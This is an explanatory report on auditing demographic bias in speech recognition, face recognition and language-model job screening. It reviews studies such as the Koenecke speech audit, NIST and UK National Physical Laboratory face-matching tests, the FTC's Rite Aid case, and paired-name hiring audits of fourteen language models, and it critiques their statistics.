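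The researchers first checked whether the services lacked words that the Black speakers used. For each service, they listed every word that appeared in any of its transcripts. Google's list covered 98.7% of the words the Black speakers had said and 98.6% of the words the white speakers had said, so missing vocabulary could not explain the gap.

They then used three public language models, including OpenAI's GPT-2, as stand-ins for the hidden ones. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of reasonable next words a model has to choose between, so lower perplexity means more predictable text. GPT-2's perplexity was 45 for the Black speakers' words and 55 for the white speakers' words, partly because the Black speakers used fewer different words. The models did have trouble with the dialect's grammar. For example, "he a pastor" had a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor".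 But such phrases were too rare to reverse the overall result.

Finally, the auditors found 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said.

| Service | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
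| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

The Black and white speakers said the same words, so the difference in errors had to come from the sound. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the acoustic models were the main cause, probably because the vendors had trained them on too little speech from Black people.

This is good evidence that sound contributes to the gap, but it does not rule out a contribution from the language models. The paper calls the gap on identical phrases "equally large", which is true of the ratio between error rates. In percentage points the gap is smaller, averaging about 10 compared with 16 for all snippets. The test also excludes, by design, any phrase that only one group uses, such as "he a pastor".

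A later study suggests that grammar also affects error rates. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, ran 10,036 CORAAL utterances through five open models. Leaving out "is" or "are" raised the error rate of the whole utterance more than dropping a final consonant did. A dropped consonant mainly affected recognition of the word it belonged to.

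"Sound" also covers more than pronunciation. It includes the room, the microphone and the recorder, and identical phrases do nothing to make these equal.

### Cassette tapes in Princeville

Interviewers recorded the Princeville interviews on cassette in 2004 and all the other interviews in the audit digitally from 2014 to 2017. Koenecke and colleagues disclosed this difference but thought it unlikely to affect their main results.

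In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) question comparisons between recordings from different places, because the place determines both the dialect and the equipment. They describe this problem as confounding by provenance. They tested Whisper, an open speech recognition model from OpenAI, on CORAAL. Its word error rate was 56% for Princeville but 25% to 27% for two sites in Georgia. They then found a documentary film in which residents of Princeville gave similar interviews, recorded with professional equipment. On 316 utterances from the film, Whisper's error rate was 29%.

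Judging by the film, poor recordings may have caused about half of Whisper's errors in Princeville. That estimate is probably too high, because the film shows different people, and film-makers tend to choose clear speakers and cut passages that are hard to follow. For Washington, CORAAL has both taped interviews from the 1960s and newer digital ones. Whisper's error rate on whole interviews was 22% for the tapes and 20% for the digital recordings. Tape alone therefore does not always raise the error rate much, although the speakers in the two sets also belong to different generations.

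Li and colleagues tested one model and no white speakers, so their study can't show how much of the racial gap would remain with equal recordings. The 2020 audit's own results allow a rough estimate. The median error rates were 38% in Princeville, 31% in Washington, 20% in Rochester, 18% in Sacramento and 15% in Humboldt County. Weighting the digital sites by their numbers of speakers gives:

Black speakers without Princeville: (39 × 31% + 13 × 20%) / 52 = 28%

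White speakers: (17 × 18% + 25 × 15%) / 42 = 16%

Excluding Princeville reduces the gap from 15 points to 12. Keeping Princeville but lowering its error rate from 38% to 20%, the reduction estimated from the film, gives a gap of about 10 points. Between two-thirds and four-fifths of the gap therefore remains after allowing for the cassettes. These estimates are approximate because they use medians and ignore any differences among the digital recordings.

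The two groups also came from different regions, with all the white speakers living in California and all the Black speakers in the East. Koenecke and colleagues argued that dialect mattered more than region, because error rates rose with the number of dialect features per word. Speakers used 0.19 features per word in Princeville, 0.088 in Washington and 0.047 in Rochester. Princeville is weak evidence for this argument, because it also had the worst recordings. The comparison between Washington and Rochester is better, because both sets of interviews were digital and dated from 2016. Rochester's error rate was close to that of the white Californians, so the gap seems to depend heavily on how people speak, and an average for "Black speakers" hides large differences among them. However, there were only 13 speakers from Rochester, so the result may not hold for the city as a whole.

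*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) uses only CORAAL interviews in which the interviewer was African American and close to the interviewee, because people may shift towards standard English when talking to a stranger.

### Sixteen speakers from the Pacific Northwest

Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* by using speakers from one region and the same recording methods. They used recordings of long-term residents of Washington State, with two men and two women from each of four groups: African American, white, Chicano and Yakama (a Native American people). In 2022 they sent about four hours of speech to four services with default settings.

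| Service | Black | White | Yakama | Chicano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 26% | 16% | 23% | 21% |
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 23% | 35% |
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 12% | 13% |
| Mean | 20% | 15% | 21% | 23% |

Black speakers had a higher average error rate than white speakers, as in 2020, even though the two groups no longer differed in region or equipment. IBM's service had no gap and Amazon's had a gap of 2 points, so the table does not support the paper's description of the gaps as consistent across services.

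Four speakers per group is also a very small sample. If error rates typically varied by about 5 points from one speaker to another, the 95% interval for the average gap would run from roughly −3 to 14 points. The paper reports a probability below 1 in 1,000 that differences this large would arise by chance. That figure must depend on the assumptions of the statistical model, because even if all four Black speakers had higher error rates than all four white speakers, a split that complete, in either direction, would occur by chance once in 35 times among eight similar people.

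The participants read single words inside a fixed phrase, "write ___ today". This removes differences in grammar and vocabulary, but it also removes the context that would usually make clear in conversation which word the speaker meant. If a service returns "write cot today" for "write caught today", it has made one error in three words, an error rate of 33%.

Scott and colleagues attribute much of the gap to particular vowels, including the one in "caught", but their counts give little support for this. The three features they counted in detail coincided with only 13 of Apple's 1,854 errors on Black speakers, less than 1%.

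This study is much better controlled than the 2020 audit, but its statistics are much weaker. Its results make region and recording equipment less likely to explain the whole gap, but 5 points is not a reliable estimate of what remains. The smaller gap is also not evidence that the services had improved, because reading a word list is a different task from talking in an interview.

*Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) studied conversations between patients and home-care nurses, which are closer to ordinary use. Amazon's general transcription service had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients, according to the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*. A gap has now appeared in three separate collections of recordings.

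### Where the gap stands now

No published test appears to compare Black and white Americans on the commercial services of 2025 or 2026. The closest is *Connecting the Dots*, a study of accents by Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026). They ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025, including Google's Chirp-3, on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared standard American or British English with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap in error rates ranged from 9 to 26 points across the sets, and it shrank significantly over time in only two of them.

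This gives reason to doubt that newer systems will close such gaps automatically, but it doesn't prove that the gaps have stayed the same. With 16 systems, only a fairly strong trend would be statistically significant. Most of the systems were open models with different purposes, so comparing them by release date doesn't show how any one product progressed. The recordings covered regional and foreign accents, such as Irish and Vietnamese, but did not include African American English.

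Vendors could probably reduce the gap by training on more suitable speech. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) reports that such training cut one recognizer's disparity by 38.9%. But the improvement may not carry over to other recordings. When Li and colleagues trained Whisper further on CORAAL, its average error rate on CORAAL fell from 34% to 27%, but its error rate on the Princeville film rose from 29% to 82%.

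The remaining errors can also distort the results of tools that customers build on the transcripts. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied software that rates how well tutors talk with students. The software rated Black tutors higher than white tutors when it used human transcripts. This advantage disappeared with automatic transcripts, because the recognizer made more errors on the Black tutors' speech. Further training on Black speech reduced the problem but did not remove it.

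### What the vendors disclosed

Koenecke and colleagues thanked the companies' speech teams for their help, so at least some people at the companies knew about the audit. The researchers urged developers to regularly measure gaps in accuracy between Black and white speakers and publish the results.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared AI incidents with companies' reports to investors, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. None of the five vendors named unequal performance across groups as a risk, either in the filings in force when the audit appeared in March 2020 or in the next ones, a few weeks later. Microsoft warned in general terms that data might contain biased information. The other four named no harm from AI in their annual reports. This is a narrow test of openness, because companies must disclose only what would matter to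 investors, and a higher error rate for some customers may not.

Researchers at the companies have been more open. *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, by Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, describes efforts at Amazon's Alexa division to find groups of users with poor recognition accuracy and reduce the differences. *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021), which Google researchers co-wrote, reports that recognition errors made African American users feel like outsiders. These papers acknowledge the problem, but a customer choosing a service would need error rates by group for the version on sale.

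### Testing chatbots with dialect

Auditors can also test whether chatbots respond equally well to questions written in different dialects. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. They used rules based on linguists' descriptions of dialects to generate versions of the same questions in several dialects, then compared the quality of the answers. Rufus gave worse answers to questions in less privileged dialects, and typing errors made the difference larger. The test needed only black-box access and examined a deployed product instead of a model behind an API.

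The main difficulty, as with the cassette tapes, is that two versions of a text may differ in more than dialect. Some earlier audits of language models paired tweets in African American English with "translations" into standard English by online workers. Harvey and colleagues found that the workers had also fixed punctuation, removed emoticons and often cut swear words. A model might therefore respond worse to the original tweet because of its swearing or informality. Generating both versions by rule avoids this, but it may produce sentences that no real speaker would write.

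## Face recognition in government tests and in use

The audits described so far sent faces or voices to a vendor's live service. For tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), vendors instead send in their face recognition software, and NIST runs it on large collections of government photographs that the vendors can't see.

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes these tests as black-box, and audits through an API are black-box too. Most of the differences between the two make NIST's results more reliable. A vendor can't tune its software to hidden photographs or change the version halfway through a test. Every algorithm processes the same pictures. NIST can run millions of comparisons, and it gets a similarity score for each one, so it can try any threshold afterwards.

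An API auditor also has some advantages, such as being able to test what customers are using that day without the vendor's participation. Vendors choose what to send to NIST, and NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* calls the submissions prototypes, so a customer may be using an older or different version. Vendors can also choose not to take part. Amazon, for example, submitted nothing to NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences. Grother also notes in the slides that NIST's benchmarks are not a certification.

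### One pair or a whole database

Face matching software does two jobs. In one-to-one verification, it compares a face with a single photograph, such as the one in a passport. In a one-to-many search, it compares a face with a gallery, a database that may hold millions of photographs. In verification, the false positive rate is also called the false match rate. In searches, the false positive rate is how often the software returns someone when the person searched for is not in the gallery.

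As in the ACLU's search for members of Congress, a tiny error rate per pair adds up over a large database. NIST's guide has a simple example in which this affects two groups very differently. A gallery contains 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software wrongly matches 1 in 100,000 pairs of women and 1 in 10 million pairs of men, and never matches a woman with a man. The false positive rates are then approximately:

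Searches for women: 20,000 / 100,000 = 20%

Searches for men: 80,000 / 10,000,000 = 0.8%

If the operator searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the gallery, about 180 women and 8 men will get at least one false match. The women will get about 200 false matches in total, because some searches return several wrong people. Women get far more false matches than men even though they are a minority in the gallery.

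The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* points out that one algorithm's false match rate for Black women, though ten times the rate for White men, is still only 0.1%, or one pair in a thousand. That is a fair point about unlocking a phone, but in a gallery with 10,000 photographs of Black women, the same rate would produce about ten false matches per search.

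Some search algorithms adjust their scores to the gallery or use an index instead of comparing every pair, and their false positive rates may hardly grow with the size of the gallery. NIST therefore tests searches separately.

Many police searches use no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps the eight most similar faces, however weak the resemblance. If the person isn't in the gallery, all eight are wrong, and the false positive rate is 100% for every group. The outcome then depends on whether a human reviewer rejects them all.

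### The 2019 study and the 2026 results

NIST's 2019 study covered 189 algorithms. It used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people from the databases of the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, according to infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019). Some photographs had race labels. For others, NIST used the person's country of birth, which was one of 24 countries.

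In NIST's tests, false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100 or more, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. Most algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black women as for White men, according to Privacy SOS, an advocacy site. The pattern depended on the algorithm. Several from China did not have a higher false match rate for East Asian faces, and Grother noted in 2022 that some Chinese algorithms make more false matches on Europeans. This is consistent with the idea that training data affects these differences, although NIST had no access to that data.

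Accuracy has improved a great deal since then. In Grother's 2026 demonstration, algorithms found his 2004 portrait among photographs of 12 million other people, even when the picture used for the search was a full profile taken ten years later. But the gaps between groups remain (Singal, 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*).

In Grother's slides, an algorithm from the company Innovatrics wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 20 to 35 and 1 in 1,550 pairs of West African men the same age, a 15-fold difference. The gap is much wider when the groups also differ in sex and age. In NIST's guide, the same algorithm's false match rate is 1 in 16,000 for young Polish men and 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65, roughly 220 times as high.

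For searches, NIST's examples include a false positive rate 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and one 19 times as high for West African women. Part of this comes from the gallery, which had 94,115 East Asian, 27,994 Eastern European and 10,675 West African women. Dividing by these numbers gives a rough comparison per person in the gallery:

East Asian women: 200 × 27,994 / 94,115 ≈ 60 times

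West African women: 19 × 27,994 / 10,675 ≈ 50 times

The two examples look very different in the search results, but the algorithms' underlying difficulty with the two groups was about the same.

In another of NIST's examples, the rate for every group was at most three times that for Eastern European women. Large gaps are therefore avoidable, and their size depends heavily on which algorithm a customer chooses. These examples don't show how common such gaps are in products on sale.

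NIST now also requires new entrants to its search test to first meet a minimum standard in one-to-one verification, according to *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026).

### Why the two kinds of error differ

A false negative usually happens because two photographs of one person look too different. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that photography can make this more common in some groups, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin or isn't adjusted for a very tall or short person. Ageing can also cause false negatives. A 2024 Clearview AI algorithm missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males when the gallery photograph was ten years old and showed them as young teenagers.

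A false positive happens when the algorithm scores two different people's faces as too similar, which can occur even with perfect photographs. The likely reason is that the algorithm was trained on too few faces from their group to tell them apart. Better cameras can therefore reduce false negatives while leaving most of the gap between groups in false positives.

Raising the match threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Suppose an algorithm gives higher scores to all pairs of faces from one group, whether or not they show the same person. With a single threshold, this group will have more false positives and fewer false negatives than the others. NIST advises customers to set the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate. That reduces false positives for this group, but the software will then miss more true matches in every group.

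### When fairness measures disagree

A buyer comparing several algorithms may want one number for fairness instead of a table of error rates. Howard (2022) compared two competing measures. The Fairness Discrepancy Rate uses the differences between groups' error rates, and NIST's Inequity Rate uses the ratios. Each combines false matches and false negatives. Two invented systems, scored in a simplified form with equal weights, show how the measures can disagree:

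| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate, best to worst group | 0.001% to 0.010% | 0.001% to 0.002% |
| False negative rate, best to worst group | 1.0% to 1.2% | 1.0% to 2.0% |
| Sum of the differences | 0.209 points | 1.001 points |
| Product of the ratios | 10 × 1.2 = 12 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

System X is fairer when measured by the differences between groups' error rates, but System Y is fairer when measured by the ratios. False match rates are so small that even a tenfold gap between groups adds almost nothing to a sum of those differences, though it largely determines a product of those ratios.

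Measures can also disagree about which system is fairer on a single kind of error. Suppose System A makes 1, 10, 10 and 10 false matches per 100,000 pairs in four groups, and System B makes 4, 4, 4 and 20. The worst group's rate is 10 times the best group's in System A and 5 times in System B, so B looks fairer. NIST also divides the worst rate by the geometric mean, which for four groups is the fourth root of the product of their rates. That gives 1.8 for A and 3.3 for B, so A looks fairer by this measure.

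The second ranking is more useful if the concern is that one group fares much worse than everyone else, as in System B. The outlier in System A is a group that does unusually well. An international standard requires the geometric-mean measure, along with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to describe income inequality. None of these measures shows whether the error rates are acceptable, so a system that wrongly matched half of all pairs in every group would get a perfect score.

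*Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports research by the company Fime and academic partners, who concluded that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias. The best measure depends on the use. A stadium looking for banned fans scans tens of thousands of people who are not on its list, so false positives matter most. At an office door, a false negative keeps an employee out. Buyers therefore need the false positive and false negative rates for each group, whichever summary the vendor prefers.

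### The UK police database

UK police run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The database holds about 19 million photographs taken in custody. The image of the unknown person may come from CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media.

The police used version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that this version dates from 2020 and was already several updates behind. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory, the national measurement institute. The laboratory was independent of Cognitec but worked for the software's customer.

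The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, in which the laboratory searched for 401 actors, extras and police cadets who had agreed to the use of their pictures. The gallery consisted of about 180,000 real custody photographs, roughly 30,000 for each gender in each of three ethnic groups. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not.

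Without a threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so there was practically no gap between groups. With a threshold, there was:

| Group | False positives at 0.85 | At 0.80 | At 0.75 | At 0.70 | Missed matches at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% | 3.1% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% | 1.0% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% | 9.9% |
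| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% | 17.0% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% | 7.9% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% | 9.5% |
| Everyone | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% | 8.1% |

The widely cited false positive rate of 9.9% for Black women applies only to a threshold of 0.80. At 0.90, the software produced no false positives in any group, but it missed 8.1% of true matches, compared with 1.0% at 0.80.

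The report does not give the threshold police used. The Home Office writes that the software found the right person in over 99% of searches at that threshold. The laboratory measured 97.4% at 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so police probably used a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps in false positives are large.

The two kinds of error also differ in which groups they affect most. Asian people had many more false positives than White people but fewer missed matches, as one would expect if the software gave all pairs of Asian faces higher scores. Black women had by far the most false positives and Black men had the most missed matches, a combination that a general shift in scores can't explain.

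The difference between Black and White women is much better established than the ratio between Black and White people's false positive rates. The test included 60 Black women, and the 95% interval around their 9.9% rate runs from about 5% to 15%, well above the rate for White women. At 0.80, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people and 0.04% for White people, a ratio of about 140. But the standard error of the White rate is as large as the rate itself, as happens when all the errors come from a single person. One more White person with a false match could have halved the ratio.

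The gap in missed matches between Black and White people (13.1% against 8.7%) is also uncertain, with a p-value of 0.033. The laboratory did not correct for multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction for the three comparisons between ethnic groups would lower the significance cut-off to 0.017, and the gap would no longer be statistically significant.

### From the test gallery to the real one

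The laboratory also estimated the gender and ethnicity of people who would wrongly appear as the top candidate, assuming that the people police searched for had the same gender and ethnic mix as those they arrested. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would be 27% of these wrong candidates, compared with 7% of arrests in the three ethnic groups. Black women would be 9%, compared with 1% of arrests, and White men would be 29%, compared with 69%.

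The laboratory concluded from such calculations that the mix of people searched for can affect the outcome more than bias in the algorithm. That is true of White men, whose share of the wrong candidates rises from 4% to 29% when the mix matches arrests instead of being even. But Asian men and Black women are still heavily overrepresented relative to their share of the searches.

The demographic mix of the gallery also matters. The laboratory used a balanced gallery, but the police database is unlikely to be balanced. If its 19 million photographs have the same mix as arrests, it holds about 190,000 of Black women, six times as many as in the test, and about 13 million of White men, more than 400 times as many. With software that compares every pair, false positives at a given threshold would be more common than in the test for every group, with the largest increase for White men. The test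 is strong evidence that the algorithm confuses some groups' faces more easily than others', but its percentages don't apply to the police database.

The pictures were also better than many that police have. They were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. The success rate of over 99% may therefore be too optimistic for a blurred frame from a security camera.

### What the police did next

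The Home Office published the results in December 2025. It announced that it had bought a new algorithm, which could run at settings with no significant differences between groups, and said it would test the algorithm in operation early in 2026. The police reissued their training and guidance. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to investigate and expected the investigation to start by the end of March 2026.

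Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the police had known about the bias for some time. Forces had successfully lobbied to keep using the biased system because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. A stricter threshold does miss some people who are in the database, but some of the lost "suspects" would have been innocent people who resembled someone else. The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the problem only in late November 2025 and called the delay disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

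The Home Office's main defence is human review. A trained operator looks at the candidates, an investigating officer checks any match, and police must find other evidence before acting. This very probably prevents many mistakes, but the laboratory tested only the algorithm, so its results can't show how many.

There are good reasons to doubt that human reviewers will catch a face search's mistakes. According to Grother's slides, people find it hard to compare unfamiliar faces, especially if they are tired, untrained or looking at a group they rarely see. In one experiment with lists of eight candidates, reviewers made a correct rejection only 72% of the time. A search also selects the most similar faces out of a huge number, so the reviewer has to judge unusually difficult cases. Grother cites Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, both of whom police wrongly arrested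 after a face search.

### Eleven camera systems, one matching algorithm

NIST and the National Physical Laboratory kept the photographs fixed to test algorithms. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019) instead tested systems that photograph faces, using a single commercial algorithm throughout, in *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*. In this test for the US Department of Homeland Security, 363 volunteers used 11 commercial systems, and the algorithm compared the new pictures with other photographs of the same people.

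The researchers estimated how much light each person's skin reflected and used regression to separate its effect from those of age, gender and other characteristics. People with darker skin generally took longer to get through and had lower similarity scores. Skin reflectance predicted these results better than self-reported race did.

The effect on similarity scores varied across systems, even though they all used the same matching algorithm. It was largest in the systems with the lowest overall accuracy and almost negligible in the most accurate one. An audit that tested only the algorithm, with one set of good photographs, would have missed these differences.

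The study supports NIST's explanation of false negatives, but the systems differed in their lighting and instructions as well as their cameras, so the cameras may not have caused every difference. The researchers compared photographs of the same person, so the results don't show whether a better camera would reduce false positives.

### Rite Aid's watchlist

Between 2012 and 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused the company of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The system had produced thousands of false positives.

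Many of the problems began with the watchlist. Rite Aid had collected tens of thousands of images from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories, and many were of poor quality. Poor images can cause false matches as well as missed ones. Grother's slides show that shrinking photographs to a very low resolution can produce a high similarity score between two different people. In one case described by the FTC, a single watchlist image set off more than 900 alerts within a week in over 130 stores across the country, more stores than one person could plausibly have visited in that time.

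Even with good images, a watchlist in a shop tends to produce mostly false alerts, because almost no one who walks in is on it. If 1,000 customers enter in a day and two are on the list, a system with a 1% false positive rate would produce about ten false alerts and at most two true ones.

Staff acted on the alerts by following customers, searching them, telling them to leave, accusing them in front of others and sometimes calling the police. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, one of the people searched was an 11-year-old girl. At an airport gate, a passenger might spend a minute with a member of staff because of the same kind of error.

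The harm was uneven because the false positive rate was higher in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities, and because Rite Aid had installed the system disproportionately in those communities. The FTC found that about 80% of all Rite Aid stores were in areas where White people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in areas where another group was. Even with equal error rates, people in these areas would have faced more false accusations.

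Rite Aid disputed the allegations. It said the system was a pilot in a limited number of stores and that it had stopped using the system before the FTC began to investigate. The case settled, so no court tested the evidence at trial. The settlement bars Rite Aid from using face recognition for security in its stores for five years.

According to the FTC, Rite Aid did not test the system's accuracy before installing it or track false positives afterwards. An outside audit of the vendor's algorithm could have shown the company that some groups were at greater risk. To count the customers whom staff wrongly confronted, someone would have had to record what happened after each alert.

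## Language models tested as job screeners

Auditors of face and speech software could count errors because they knew who was in each photograph and what each speaker had said. Audits of hiring have no correct answers to check against, because nobody knows whether an invented applicant deserved an interview. Researchers therefore use correspondence tests, or paired-name audits, in which they submit applications that differ only in the name, choose names that signal different groups, and compare the replies.

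### Résumés sent to employers

The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They sent 4,870 résumés in reply to newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago, usually two stronger and two weaker ones per ad. In each pair, one résumé had a White-sounding name and the other a Black-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names got callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names.

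Of 1,323 employers, 1,166 treated applicants with White-sounding and Black-sounding names equally, nearly always because they called nobody. The evidence of a gap comes from the other 157, of whom 111 favoured the White-sounding names and 46 favoured the Black-sounding ones.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,643 applications to 108 large companies through the companies' own hiring websites. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of the applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names. Adjusting for other differences left a gap of 2.1 percentage points. A fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women were contacted equally often on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

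### What a name signals

A first name can also suggest a person's age, region, income and parents' education. An employer who passes over an applicant named Lakisha might be reacting to her presumed social class as well as her race.

Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth records to choose names that were much more common in one racial group than in the other. They also asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which many did not take to be Black. They then compared each name's callback rate with the typical education of mothers who had chosen it, and found little relationship. Kline and colleagues found no clear evidence that individual first names mattered within a given race and sex.

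These checks make race the most likely explanation for the employers' behavior, but they don't show what a language model associates with the same names. Many Black Americans have names that don't signal race, so the results apply most directly to people with distinctive names.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, recommend that auditors use several names per group, so that they don't mistake the effect of one unusual name for a group effect. They also recommend measuring how often a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same, because a name that changes answers no more often than that may have no effect.

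### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao, Jiang and Yan applied the method to language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026). They told each of 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get a phone screen. They made four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real job postings, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. The names came from the two field experiments.

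The table shows seven of the models. A positive gap favours White-coded names.

| Model | Release | "Yes" answers | "Yes" to White-coded name only | "Yes" to Black-coded name only | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
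| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 49% | 543 | 792 | −1.04 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White-coded names by 2.12 points. Gao and colleagues say this is larger than the gap among human employers, which they put at 1.6 points. But the published figure from Kline and colleagues is 2.1 points, so the model's gap is practically equal to the employers'.

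Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black-coded names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four had no significant gap. Two of the nine results would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for testing 14 models. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models, probably caused by changes in the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text. They may be right, but only one of their models dates from 2023, and they did not test the effect of any training method. The stronger finding is that 13 models from eight companies do not reproduce the usual human pattern.

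### The paired test

When GPT-3.5-turbo gives both applicants in a pair the same answer, the pair can't show which name the model favours. That leaves 1,396 pairs with split decisions, 953 one way and 443 the other. If race made no difference, about 698 would go each way.

McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

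Anything above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so chance is not a serious explanation here. The size of the gap comes from dividing the same difference by all the pairs:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12%

The four pairs made for one job posting are not fully independent, so the researchers also calculated an interval by resampling whole postings. It runs from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

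An audit this large can find gaps that a smaller one would miss. If GPT-3.5-turbo behaved the same way in an audit of 480 pairs, it would produce about 19 splits one way and 9 the other. The test statistic would be 2.9, which is not significant.

How serious a 2.12-point gap is depends on how many applicants the screener accepts. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted about 92% of White-coded and 90% of Black-coded applicants, so its impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group) was about 0.98. In the two field experiments it was 0.92 and 0.67. The same gap looks much larger when measured by rejections, because GPT-3.5-turbo rejected Black-coded applicants roughly a quarter more often than White-coded ones.

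The split decisions also show that a model without a racial gap may still react to names. GPT-5.4-mini had 1,775 split decisions, more than GPT-3.5-turbo had, but they were almost evenly divided. Some may be due to particular names and others to inconsistency. Gao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and treated the answers as fixed. Young and Matthews cite evidence that models can change their answers even at such settings.

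### Three ways to ask the question

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) examined whether an audit's result depends on how the auditor asks the question. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking several side by side. If hiring worked the same way, an auditor could get either result by choosing the format.

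Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to two open models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3, and three closed ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests covered hiring, lending and medical triage, with 12 basic applications in each domain and 40 names signalling four racial groups and two genders. Each model rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked sets of four.

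There were 36 planned comparisons, one for each combination of three domains, three formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female). None was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the reversal between rating and ranking did not appear.

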